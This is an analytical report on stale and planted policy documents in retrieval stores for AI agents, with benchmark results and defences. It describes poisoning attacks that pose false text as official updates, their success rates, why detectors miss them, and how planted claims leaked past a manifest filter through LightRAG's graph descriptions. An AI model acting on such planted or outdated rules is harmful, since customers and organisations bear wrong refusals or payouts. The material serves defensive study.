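A document store can also contain rules that are not yet in force. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system on building regulations 18 days before a set of amendments took effect. With the two larger document collections, which already contained the amendments, the system presented a future provision as current when answering one of five questions. Five questions are too few to estimate a rate. The system answered correctly when asked directly whether a provision was in force, but it left out the starting date when the question was about something else, as a customer's question about returning a lamp would be.

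The causes differ most in d, the number of days of exposure. A scheduled re-indexing job limits the delay to the interval between runs, if the job works. An approval stays pending until the reviewer gets through the backlog. An old page or a remembered exception can stay in use indefinitely, so it can affect far more requests than a short delay in approving a much more important rule.

### What an old passage does to an answer

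*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the first large benchmark of how outdated passages harm retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers used a text-comparison program to find sentences edited between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, beginning with June and July 2024. A small language model, trained on 2,000 sentence pairs that three people had checked, then separated changes of fact from changes of wording with 96.8% accuracy. For each change of fact, another model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them in their tests.

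An answer scores 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is some form of "I don't know", and −1 if it is wrong or misleading. The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong or misleading ones. The table compares two conditions. In the first, the model received one current passage and two irrelevant ones. In the second, it also received one outdated passage.

| Model | Score without the outdated passage | Score with it | Wrong answers without it | Wrong answers with it |
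|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 66 | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 49 | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73 | 34 | 4% | 20% |

Ouyang and colleagues summarise the loss as at least 20%, and here it ranges from 23 to 39 points. Clutter alone doesn't explain the loss, since the largest model lost less than two points even with six irrelevant passages. An outdated passage does more damage because it looks like an answer to the question.

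The models did worse still when they received only the outdated passage. With neither passage, they mostly admitted that they didn't know, which scores 0, but with only the outdated one they often gave its answer confidently and scored −1. An outdated passage alone was therefore worse than none. This result depends partly on scoring a wrong answer below a missing one, which is reasonable for an agent that can move money. The shop's agent can pass the customer to staff if it finds no returns rule, but it pays the refund if it finds only the 60-day page. The comparison assumes that an agent stops when it finds nothing, and one that makes up a returns period loses this advantage. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated company documents, includes questions about pairs of near-identical documents because a system that retrieves only the superseded one will report it as fact.

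Search did little to keep the old passages out. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine over current and historical articles. Without any adjustment for age, its top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When they made the engine favour recent documents, those figures fell to 50% and 70%. *StaleBench* (2026) reports a similar result for agent memory, where the retriever favoured the stale version about 53% of the time, close to chance.

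The prompt gave the current date and the date each passage last changed, and included an instruction to prefer the most recent information. The order of the passages still strongly affected the scores. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84 when the newer one came first and 61 when it came last, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 8 when the newer one came first and 62 when it came last. Because an order that raises one model's score can lower another's, an organisation that changes its model needs to measure P(acted on, given retrieved) again.

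Facts on Wikipedia change for different reasons than rules in a rule store do. Ouyang and colleagues took their outdated passages from earlier versions of the same articles, so the passages closely resemble the current ones. They list this as a limitation because outdated material on the web is more varied. For a rule store, it is closer to a strength, because an outdated policy is usually a near copy of its replacement. The models' age is a bigger problem, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them.

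### Newer measurements

Outdated documents can still mislead better models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on 317 cases in which an official source had reversed earlier guidance: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. Each model answered the question first without any document, then with one outdated document. The test counted a failure only if a correct answer became wrong. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but adding the outdated document made 74 of its 83 correct medical answers wrong.

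The other measurements of this effect came from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, so their method is more up to date than the models they tested. When the prompt told the model to follow the document, the failure rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four models and the four subjects, and was lowest for software. When the prompt presented the outdated document neutrally, the document overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%.

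The higher figures are probably the better guide for a rule store, because an organisation wants its agent to follow the documents it retrieves. The models in this experiment had also learned the right answer in training and could have compared the document with it, which a company's agent cannot do.

Printing a date on the document helped little. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and altered only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the guidance was valid on one date and superseded on the other. The models hardly adjusted. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An organisation that records each rule's publication date but not its end date should therefore not assume that this lowers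 its risk by much.

These were answers to questions, whereas Shen and colleagues measured which action an agent chose. In two of their set-ups, the store returned a revoked policy together with its replacement, in one case only because the researchers had turned off a default filter. The agents chose the action that the revoked policy allowed and the current one forbade in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%), and in none of the trials where the revoked records were withheld. Rates for the nine models ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%, and the more capable models were not consistently safer.

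Results varied more by scenario than by model. In three scenarios where the agent's standing instructions did not mention the action, agents followed the revoked policy in 87% of trials. In five others, where the instructions forbade the action, the rate was 13%, and most of the failures came from a single scenario about deleting backups. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the prohibition alone. The search ranked the revoked policy first every time, which Shen and colleagues attribute partly to its more absolute wording. The revoked policy might rank first less often in a store where old and new rules are worded similarly.

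One small test found almost no harm. Sulpovar and colleagues wrote archived versions of six company documents that contradicted the current ones, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 thirty questions about the points of conflict. It answered 28 correctly when a keyword search covered both versions, and 27 when the archived versions were removed. One error with both versions present was clearly an outdated answer, about the format of error messages, but other errors arose because the search missed the right document. The lead author's company develops a product for keeping old versions out of an agent's reach, so it had no interest in finding this result. The test is too small to establish that old versions are harmless, but it does show that a high failure rate is not inevitable.

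### An agent that was too strict

In all of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, the old policy was the more permissive one. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) gives the clearest account of an outdated rule in a working system, and in that case the old rule was stricter. The system was a group of agents that ran identity checks, known as know-your-customer checks, on applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. The agents looked up the lender's policy to decide whether an applicant needed additional verification, and the system settled about four in five cases on the day they arrived.

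The lender's compliance team relaxed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed the additional verification. An automated feed delivered the new document, but a person still had to approve it before it could enter the live store. Meanwhile, the agent kept retrieving the old version and requiring checks from customers who were now exempt. Even selecting the highest approved version would have returned the old policy. Internal audit found the error, which neither the agents nor the system's monitoring had detected.

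Guda and colleagues are inconsistent about the sign-off gate. They blame the failure on the wait for its approval, but elsewhere they describe it as part of the remedy introduced afterwards. They also don't report how many applicants the error affected or how long it lasted. The case shows that this kind of drift happens in practice, but it gives no rate to use in an estimate.

The extra checks did not let anyone obtain credit improperly, but they delayed customers and imposed demands that the lender had decided to drop. Guda and colleagues saw a possible breach of the US ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices towards consumers. A lender could also lose applicants who give up partway through. The organisation usually bears the first loss, such as a refund it didn't owe, when a rule becomes stricter and the agent stays lax, while the customer usually bears it when a rule is relaxed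 and the agent stays strict. Because these errors don't cancel out, an estimate should count both and value the losses from each separately.

Excessive strictness is also easier to miss. The relaxed policy no longer required the check but did not forbid it, so the agent may not have bypassed policy by running it. Monitoring that looks only for forbidden actions and skipped steps would have missed this. Customers are unlikely to report the problem, because a credit applicant, unlike a shopper refused a refund, has little reason to know that the lender has just exempted people with a high score.

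### Restrictions that agents do not recheck

An agent might correct an outdated restriction by looking up its source before relying on it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, August 2026) tested whether agents do this when they can check only some of their memories. The experiment gave each agent six one-line memories inherited from earlier work at a business with declining results. Each memory linked to its source record, and the agent could open two of the six records before deciding.

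According to one memory, a targeted discount had reduced customer retention and was not to be used again. In this version of the scenario, a later record had withdrawn the prohibition, but nobody had updated the memory. The agent chose which records to open, learned that a competitor had cut its prices again, and then picked one of five actions. The discount was now the tempting choice, and the current record allowed it. Opening that memory's source would have shown the agent both the original record and the correction.

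In the main runs, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI opened the record behind the prohibition in 20% of cases in the first run and 23% in the second. Choosing two records at random would have included it a third of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the restriction from the memory but kept its positive content, the rates rose to 67% and 73%. The models seem to have treated the prohibition as settled and checked other records instead.

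Where the correction existed, the agents followed the outdated prohibition in 77% of cases in the first run and 75% in the second. The rate was also 75% in a separate scenario about a cheap supplier that had delivered late in the past. The agents failed almost entirely because they didn't check. In the first run, all 32 agents that opened the right record made the decision it supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't open it.

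Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two checks to the outdated memory's source, without allowing any more checks. Decisions in line with the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150, an increase of 74 percentage points. The increase was 73 points in the second run, 61 in the supplier scenario, and 62 in a later test of ten more models from ten organisations. The experimenter knew which memory was out of date, but a working agent doesn't, so the results measure how much harm a well-chosen check could prevent but don't show how to choose it.

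Showing the agent the date of the latest record behind each memory did not measurably help it choose the right memory to check. A single instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of the available actions raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150. This result is less general than it looks, because the outdated limit was also the one blocking the tempting action. In a store with many valid restrictions, the same instruction could use up the agent's checks on rules that haven't changed.

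The agents failed partly because they could open only a few records. In one set of tests, agents that could open two of the six records reached the right one 17% of the time, and agents that could open four reached it 89% of the time. A company's agent may have hundreds of remembered rules and time to check only a few, which is closer to the first condition. Models also differed widely, and in one run Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the restriction every time. Nakayashiki wrote the outdated state into every scenario, so the 75–77% is a failure rate for cases where a restriction has already lapsed. It doesn't measure how often restrictions lapse in real stores, which has to come from the organisation's own record of rule changes.

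### Liability for a wrong statement of policy

An error can lead to a legal claim even if the agent only misstated a rule and took no action. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, under which the airline did not accept applications after travel.

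Moffatt bought two tickets for about C$1,630, applied within the 90 days and was refused. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the company was responsible for everything on that website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. He found negligent misrepresentation because the company had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them and lost money. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

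The case can't count towards an estimate of how often outdated rules cause errors, because without a record of what the chatbot drew on, nobody outside Air Canada can tell what caused this one. Rivers recorded that the company had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The reply could have come from an old version of the policy, a badly written script, a correct passage that the software misread, or a language model's invention. The chatbot may not have used a large language model at all, since the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its headline, Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a law firm's note on the decision, attributes the policy to fabrication by the chatbot, but the tribunal made no such finding.

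The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, which it could decide without knowing the cause of the error. Having the correct rule on another page was not enough. A company whose store holds both a current rule and an outdated one could be in a similar position if its agent quotes the outdated one. As Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court, though its decision is a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The sum was small, but many customers can receive the same wrong answer from an outdated rule, and each of them may have a claim.

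## Admitting a new or changed rule to the store

When a rule changes, the agent keeps applying the old version until the new one enters the store. Admitting new rules quickly therefore limits drift, but it also helps attackers by giving reviewers less time to notice a false page.

A reviewer often can't tell whether a new page is genuine by reading it. Suppose the shop's store gives a returns period of 60 days and someone submits a page that gives 30. The new page contradicts the stored rule whether it is genuine or forged. Rejecting every page that contradicts the store would keep out many planted rules, but also every genuine change to an existing rule.

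### Planted text that poses as an update

Language models tend to trust information that appears to be recent, and several published attacks rely on this. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack called CorruptRAG, in which planted text presents a false answer as the newer one. The attacker adds one text per question and knows the correct answer, but can't see the store's contents or the internals of the retriever and the model. Across three question collections and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 48% to 83% for a single text made by the method from *PoisonedRAG*.

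Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to detect planted text. On one collection, it caught 95% of the attacks that contained an explicit command but only 10% of those disguised as updates. In the tests with updates, it flagged 20% of clean inputs. Screening submissions this way might therefore reject a larger share of genuine pages than of fake updates.

Two later studies used more elaborate accounts of an update. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question. They tested four small models, and the planted documents competed with few genuine passages. Two of the collections had 200 or fewer, and the third, where success was lowest, had 9,139. The small collections are less of a limitation for a company's rule store, which may be just as small.

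Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested planted documents that pose as corrections to an official record in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026). The attacker could ask the system six questions beforehand. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded for 82% of the questions in each of two collections and 40% in the third. In one of the two collections with 82% success, a planted document that simply asserted the false answer succeeded 55% of the time, so posing as an official correction seems to help considerably. Results also varied by model, and the average success rate across four models and three collections was 60%.

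All three studies asked small or older models general-knowledge questions. The strongest current models may be harder to mislead. But the models in these studies, like those in the tests with outdated documents, could often fall back on an answer learned in training, which a shop's agent can't do.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis from November 2026, tested something closer to a rule store, a question-answering system on official UK building guidance that used a DeepSeek model released that September. In each of three cases, the experimenter added an invented amendment notice that changed one value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The system answered each question three times on each of two document collections. All 18 answers gave the invented value and presented it as current.

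The thesis's main scoring rule counted none of these as a successful attack, because the answers also gave the genuine value, describing it as the earlier requirement. Anyone who tests a rule store for planted updates therefore has to check which rule the agent treats as current, not only whether the answer contains the genuine value.

These results fit Ahmed and colleagues' findings on outdated documents. A printed date hardly affected the models they tested, but a statement that the guidance had ended usually did, at least for the larger ones. A planted update likewise states that the genuine rule has ended. Instructing an agent to follow whichever rule is described as the newest therefore reduces the risk from outdated rules but increases the risk from planted ones. The agent needs to learn which version is newer from the admission process, because an attacker has less influence over that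 process than over the text of a page.

### What a review costs in delay

Suppose the shop changes six rules a month, each change takes effect on the day someone submits it, and review takes two days. Counting one rule-day for each day that one outdated rule stays in use, the monthly total is

6 changes × 2 days = 12 rule-days.

If review takes four hours, six changes a month leave outdated rules in place for a total of 24 hours, or one rule-day. The change in the returns period affected four of the 40 daily requests (10%). If every change affects as many, a two-day review exposes 48 requests a month to an outdated rule, compared with four for a four-hour review.

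The longer review has to prevent enough harm from planted rules to justify this. Suppose an attacker submits a planted rule once every ten months on average, and a planted rule that gets past the reviewer stays in use for 30 days. If the four-hour review misses half of planted rules and the two-day review misses a tenth, the expected monthly totals are

0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 planted rule-days with four hours, and

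0.1 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.3 planted rule-days with two days.

The longer review prevents 1.2 planted rule-days a month but adds 11 outdated rule-days. It is worthwhile only if a day under a planted rule is more than about nine times as harmful as a day under an outdated one. That is possible, because an attacker chooses the planted rule and can send many requests while it is in force. These figures are invented, but an organisation needs to estimate its own before deciding how long a review should take.

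A longer review isn't necessarily more careful. If a page waits two days for a reviewer who reads it in twenty minutes, most of the delay adds nothing to security. The shop could shorten the queue by appointing a second reviewer, which would reduce drift without making an attack easier.

Review causes no drift at all if it finishes before the rule takes effect. The delay for each change is

max(0, review time − notice),

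where notice is the time between submission and the start of the effective window. If the shop decides in mid-February to shorten its returns period on 1 March, it can approve the page in February and release it on the day. The conflict between speed and safety then remains only for changes that can't wait. An attacker can claim that a change is urgent, so an emergency route needs at least as much protection as the normal one.

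### Allow-lists, manifests and signatures

A source allow-list restricts the store to documents from named places, such as the policy team's folder. It blocks a document emailed by a stranger, but not one changed by an attacker who can edit a listed source, so it offers little protection if it includes a folder that 200 employees can edit. It also does nothing about outdated rules, because they came from an approved source. If the legal department announces an urgent change through a channel that isn't on the list, the allow-list blocks the new rule and the old one stays in use longer.

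A hash manifest is stricter. It lists each approved file with its hash, so the store can reject both added and altered files. An attacker then has to change the manifest as well. Staff have to keep the manifest current, because a new rule stays out until someone lists it and an old one stays in until someone removes it. If they update it on the day of every change, it works against both planted and outdated rules.

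With digital signatures, the author signs a document with a private key, and the store uses the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text. Nobody has to update a central list of files, so a new rule from a recognised author can enter within seconds, which makes signatures the fastest of these three controls. A signature shows who signed a rule and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the rule is true or still in force.

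An insider with valid credentials can therefore sign a planted rule, and so can someone who steals an author's key, until the organisation revokes the key. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the insider case in RAGShield, a study of false numerical claims in government document systems. An insider who could sign documents succeeded as often against a store that checked only provenance as against one with no defence. A false returns period is also a numerical claim.

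The signature on an outdated rule also remains valid, so anyone who can upload files could put the old page back. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design for company systems run by agents that prevents this by numbering each published set of policies. The system rejects any set numbered below a minimum. The organisation can restore an earlier policy only by deciding to publish its content again under a new number.

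### The route a manifest left open

The building-guidance experiments show what can happen when a store checks its manifest too late. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* used LightRAG, an open-source system that searches a knowledge graph as well as text chunks. When LightRAG indexes a document, a language model extracts the things the document mentions, such as a staircase or a fire door, and writes short descriptions of them and their relationships. These descriptions later go into the prompt with the retrieved chunks.

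The experimenter planted false passages for 72 questions and asked each question three times. Without a defence, the attacker's value replaced the correct one in 15.7% of answers, and 42% of answers were correct. The experimenter then added a filter that ranked each chunk partly by whether its source file was in the official manifest with a matching hash. Attack success fell to 2.3%, and correct answers rose to 86%. Accuracy on 78 questions that the attack had not targeted went from 90% to 92%.

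Planted chunks ranked low because their files were missing from the manifest, not because the filter detected anything false. A genuine document missing from the manifest would have ranked just as low. A variant of the filter that used the graph differently reduced accuracy by 32 points when no planted text was present, so the original filter's small loss of accuracy depended on its configuration.

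The remaining 2.3% came from five answers, none of which cited a planted chunk. The experimenter captured the full prompts for two similar cases from a later run and found the planted claim in the graph descriptions every time. LightRAG had extracted the claim during indexing, before the filter ran, and the descriptions did not record which document they came from.

Another test used a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and 20 questions whose answers depended on it. The system answered 3 questions correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was indexed and listed in the manifest, and 17 when it was indexed but not listed, although the filter should have withheld it in that last case.

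Forgetting to register a genuine amendment seems to have done no harm here, probably because its wording still reached the model. The filter withheld the amendment's chunks, but the graph descriptions included its wording for 14 of the 16 questions where the experimenter could trace it. The planted text reached the model by the same route. If the filter had closed that route, the unlisted amendment would probably have helped little, and the score would have been closer to 3 than to 17.

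Neither the manifest nor the graph could distinguish a planted amendment from a genuine one that nobody had registered. The filter withheld the chunks of both, and the graph let the content of both through. Someone who can check with the issuing body has to tell them apart. The thesis recommends admitting documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process that runs before indexing. No descriptions have been extracted by then, so a rejected document leaves nothing behind.

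To withdraw a rule, the shop also has to remove everything that software derived from the rule's page. If it deletes its 60-day page but keeps a graph or summary built from it, the agent may still find the old period there. The shop can remove all the derived texts only if each one has a record of its source.

### Sign-off gates and version control

A sign-off gate lets a person check whether anyone decided to change the rule, which no hash or signature can establish. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring several sources to agree before new information overturns an established fact. This works poorly inside a rule store, because on the day of a genuine change the new page is the only document there that supports it. The reviewer has to confirm the change outside the store, for example by reading the minutes of the meeting that approved it or by calling the head of customer service on a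 number that doesn't come from the submission.

Review is also a good time to withdraw the old rule. If the reviewer must name the page that the new rule replaces, approval can add the new page and withdraw the old one in a single step. Without this requirement, even a careful review can leave two contradictory rules in the store.

Approval gates fail when the reviewer approves a convincing forgery, or approves pages unread because too many are waiting. They also delay good changes, as when the consumer lender's agent kept requiring checks while a relaxed policy awaited approval. A gate on the policy folder also doesn't cover the notes an agent saves to its own memory, where a false policy can arrive without anyone submitting a document.

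ContextNest, the store that Sulpovar and colleagues designed, combines a sign-off gate with version control. Every document is either a draft or published, and the agent can retrieve only published ones. A reference to a document leads to its latest published version by default but can specify an earlier one, so auditors can still see the old text. Each entry in a document's history includes a hash that depends on the content, author, time and version number, and on the entries before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later hash.

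This can reveal that someone edited a rule after its approval or backdated a change, but only if somebody runs the check. A person who can rewrite the entire history could recompute all the hashes, so an organisation should also keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. Sulpovar and colleagues state that the hashes provide evidence of tampering but don't prevent it.

In governed mode, new documents start as drafts, and someone other than the author must approve them. The software that changes a document's status enforces this, so an author can't get round it by using a different interface. An attacker with one stolen account can draft a planted rule but can't publish it. The store also assigns each document a reviewer, looking first for someone responsible for that document, then for its folder, then for its subject tag, and finally for the whole store. The returns page can therefore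 go to someone who knows whether the returns period has changed.

By default, ContextNest approves every new document as soon as someone creates it, unless the organisation switches on governed mode. Switching takes one line of configuration, but the earlier automatic approvals stay in the record. Unreviewed documents presumably stay published too, so the organisation would have to review them afterwards. Sulpovar and colleagues say their security claims do not cover a reviewer who approves false information.

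How well the design protects against outdated rules depends on how staff file a change. If they save the 30-day period as a new version of the returns page, the agent no longer receives the 60-day version. If they upload it as a separate document, the store has two published documents, each in its latest version, and no basis for ranking one above the other.

The evidence that ContextNest improves answers is thin. In the thirty-question test with archived company documents, the model answered 29 questions correctly when ContextNest selected the documents and 28 when a keyword search covered old and new versions together.

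### New documents on a deadline

Provisional visibility is an attempt to have both speed and checking. In the version that Xu and colleagues built, a new document becomes searchable at once, but only until a deadline. If no check has approved it by then, the store hides it, and it can return only after passing the check. The time for which an unchecked document stays searchable, E, has an upper limit:

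E ≤ T + δ,

where T is the time allowed and δ is the time the search takes to stop returning the document after the deadline passes. The timer runs separately from the queue of checks. Otherwise a backlog would delay the deadline too, just when the store needed it most.

Xu and colleagues compared four admission policies on a collection of 600 newsgroup posts. They added six planted texts and a few genuine ones while a backlog delayed the checks. The deadline was one second.

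| Admission policy | Retrievals of planted text (median) | When genuine text became searchable |
|---|---|---|
| Admit at once, never check | 49 | At once |
| Admit at once, check when possible | 34 | At once |
| Admit at once, hide at the deadline if unchecked | 7 | At once, but with a later gap of about 5 seconds |
| Check before admitting | 0 | After about 6 seconds |

The deadline cut retrievals of planted text by about four-fifths. It made no difference when there was no backlog, because the checks finished before the deadline. Doubling the deadline from one second to two doubled retrievals from 7 to 14, so exposure depends directly on how much time the organisation allows.

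Under the backlog, every genuine document also reached its deadline unchecked and disappeared for a while. In a rule store, such a gap could be worse than a delay. Suppose review takes two days and the deadline is one day. The shop's new 30-day rule would apply on the first day, vanish on the second and return on the third. If the old page came back on the second day, customers with identical purchases would get different answers from one day to the next. The agent would have no returns rule that day if the old page had already gone.

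In the earlier example with six changes a month, this arrangement would halve the outdated rule-days from 12 to 6, assuming the old rule applies during the gap. But every planted rule would be usable for up to a day, even if the reviewer caught every one. An attacker who knows when the page goes live can send a refund request that same hour. Provisional visibility therefore suits opening hours or delivery estimates better than rules that release money.

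The deadline also doesn't help after a check wrongly approves a document. Xu and colleagues built a detector that caught 125 of 128 planted texts of the kind it was designed for, but only 4 of 64 of another kind. It also rejected 65 of 320 genuine texts. When they used its decisions to admit 300 documents, it approved 38 planted texts, and all 38 were still searchable when the test ended. Filtering passages after retrieval may catch some of these, but the admission process has already treated them as trustworthy.

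An organisation that later discovers a planted document has to decide how much else to hide. Xu and colleagues tested hiding everything from the same source, everything from the same batch, or only the affected items. All three removed every planted text. Collateral removal of genuine content was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. An organisation that suspects an account was stolen may have to hide everything the account submitted, and the agent then loses current rules along with planted ones. Detailed provenance records keep this loss small.

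### Treating restrictions and permissions differently

Goujon proposes admitting restrictive changes faster than permissive ones. A permissive change, such as raising a spending limit, needs two signatures before it takes effect. A restrictive change, such as lowering the limit, takes effect as soon as one authorised person approves it, and the others hear about it afterwards. Goujon's reason is that refusing an action creates no new security risk. The proposal is a design with no test results.

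This suits refunds because the shop may never recover money that an agent wrongly pays out, whereas staff can still approve a refund that the agent wrongly refused. On the fast route, the authorised person can use only the options that the current signed policy already provides, such as lowering a ceiling or removing a type of action, and can't introduce new text. The change then goes through the ordinary process with two signatures.

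The proposal would not have helped the consumer lender's customers. The genuine change in that case relaxed a rule, so it would have needed two signatures and might have waited even longer. If half of the shop's six monthly changes are relaxations and each waits two days, the store accumulates six rule-days a month in which the agent is too strict, and almost none in which it is too lenient. The organisation avoids losses of its own by making its customers bear the effects of slow review.

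An attacker may also want to add a restriction, for instance to harm a competitor's service. The building-guidance experiments tested planted passages on 127 questions, using one false value that loosened the requirement and one that tightened it for each question. The success rate was about 18% in both cases. A route that admits restrictions immediately therefore also needs protection against planted rules, and one authorised person is easier to deceive or impersonate than two.

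It can also be hard to tell which changes are restrictions. A shorter returns period prohibits some refunds, but it also allows the agent to turn away customers it previously had to serve. Staff would admit the change at once if they classified it by its effect on payments, but would ask for two signatures if they classified it by its effect on customers' rights.

Goujon does recognise that needless refusals do harm, and sets a target of wrongly refusing less than 0.5% of legitimate actions in general and less than 2% for administrative work. These targets let us work out how long a mistaken restriction could last before it breaches them. Suppose the correct period is 60 days and someone cuts it to 30 by mistake. The shop gets 40 requests a day, nearly all legitimate, and the agent now wrongly refuses four of them. A 0.5% limit allows six wrongful refusals in a month of 1,200 requests, so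 the mistake would use up the allowance in a day and a half. Under the 2% limit it would take six days.

Applying a restriction immediately is easier to justify if it expires unless a second person confirms it. If it expired after one day, the mistaken returns period would affect four customers. If the agent passed their requests to staff while the restriction was unconfirmed, those customers would face a delay instead of a refusal, and the shop would still be protected against paying out under a planted rule.

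## Retrieving the rule that is in force and that applies

A document store that keeps old rules for auditors will hold both the shop's 60-day returns page and the 30-day one, however carefully it screens new pages. The search has to pick the right page for each request, and comparing the customer's question with the text of the pages gives almost no indication of which one that is.

### Why similarity does not separate versions

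An outdated rule usually matches a question about as well as its replacement does, so which version ranks higher is largely a matter of chance. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example close to the shop's, a policy that changes from 30 days to 60.

The store could instead compare each new document with the existing ones on arrival and treat a close match as an update. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested whether similarity can support this on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Restatements of a fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original, and contradictions had 0.81, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Whatever similarity threshold Yadav used, at most two-thirds of the pairs above it were restatements. A shop that discarded near-identical uploads as duplicates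 could therefore lose an update to its own rules.

A replacement can also be worded so differently that the search never finds it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a software flaw that one document disclosed and a later release note reported as fixed. In a collection of 2,300 documents, the release note ranked 420th for a question about the flaw, so the system answered that no fix existed. The shop would have the same problem if it announced the 30-day period only in a general notice about its terms of sale, and raising k from 3 to 10 would not help.

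The store therefore needs to record each rule's version, approval and dates in separate fields, and the search needs to use them.

### A procedure for selecting one version

Guda and colleagues, who reported the consumer lender's outdated policy, set out a retrieval procedure built on such fields:

1. Query the policy store by workflow (the type of task, such as a refund) and jurisdiction.
2. Keep only the approved versions.
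3. Keep only the versions whose effective window includes the present moment.
4. If none remains, log this and refuse to continue.
5. Otherwise take the highest version.
6. Check the version's digest, which is another name for its hash. If it is wrong, log this and refuse.
7. Log the version used and pass it on.

Either refusal sends the case to a person. The procedure doesn't use similarity, so unusual wording can't cause it to miss a page, but someone has to label every document with its workflow and jurisdiction. The procedure also returns only one policy, so a task governed by several documents would require one run per document.

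The customer who bought a lamp on 10 March asks for a refund on 24 April. If the shop filed the 60-day page as version 1, ending on 28 February, and the 30-day page as version 2, starting on 1 March, the query finds both pages, and both are approved. The third step removes the 60-day page. The 30-day page passes the digest check, and the agent declines the refund.

If the shop forgot to enter an end date for the 60-day page, both pages survive the third step, but the fifth step still selects version 2. If staff also uploaded the 30-day page as a separate document, the procedure fails as ContextNest does, because each page counts as the latest version of its own document.

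With a planted 60-day page, the result depends on what the attacker managed to do:

- If the attacker added the page without approval, the second step removes it.
- If the attacker changed the text of the approved 30-day page, the digest no longer matches and the agent refuses to continue. The attacker gets no refund, but neither does anyone else until staff restore the page.
- If the attacker got the page approved as version 3 with a current effective window, it passes every step. The fifth step even prefers it to the genuine rule, because its number is higher.

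Guda and colleagues state that the check assumes the store's labels are correct, and that it will pass when it should fail if the store wrongly labels a page as approved. The procedure is therefore only as reliable as the admission process that fills in the fields.

### When a replacement is waiting for approval

The procedure would not have prevented the lender's own error, because the outdated policy was still the highest approved version. Guda and colleagues therefore propose amending it so that the effective dates set by the compliance team take priority over the order of approvals. A delivered but unapproved successor would count as a sign that the current version is about to be replaced, and the affected cases would then go to a person.

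At the shop, if a new returns page waits two days for review and 40 refund requests arrive each day, staff have to handle 80 requests. They could instead handle only the requests whose outcome differs between the two versions. If that is 10% of them, as in the earlier example, staff handle eight. The agent can safely decide the others, since the result is the same whether or not the reviewer approves the new page.

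The amendment also gives attackers a new way to cause disruption. Anyone who can submit a page to the approval queue can divert refund requests to staff, even if the page is never approved. Staff can handle one such attempt, but the shop should restrict who may submit a successor to an existing rule.

Guda and colleagues have published a reference implementation that includes an outdated-policy scenario and the remedy. It runs on synthetic data, and they report no results from using the amendment in the lender's system.

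### In force on which date

The third step tests whether a rule is in force now, but sometimes the rule that applies is one that was in force earlier. The customer who bought a lamp on 20 February and writes on 6 April may still be entitled to 60 days. The procedure removes the 60-day page because the rule on it is no longer in force, and the agent wrongly declines the refund.

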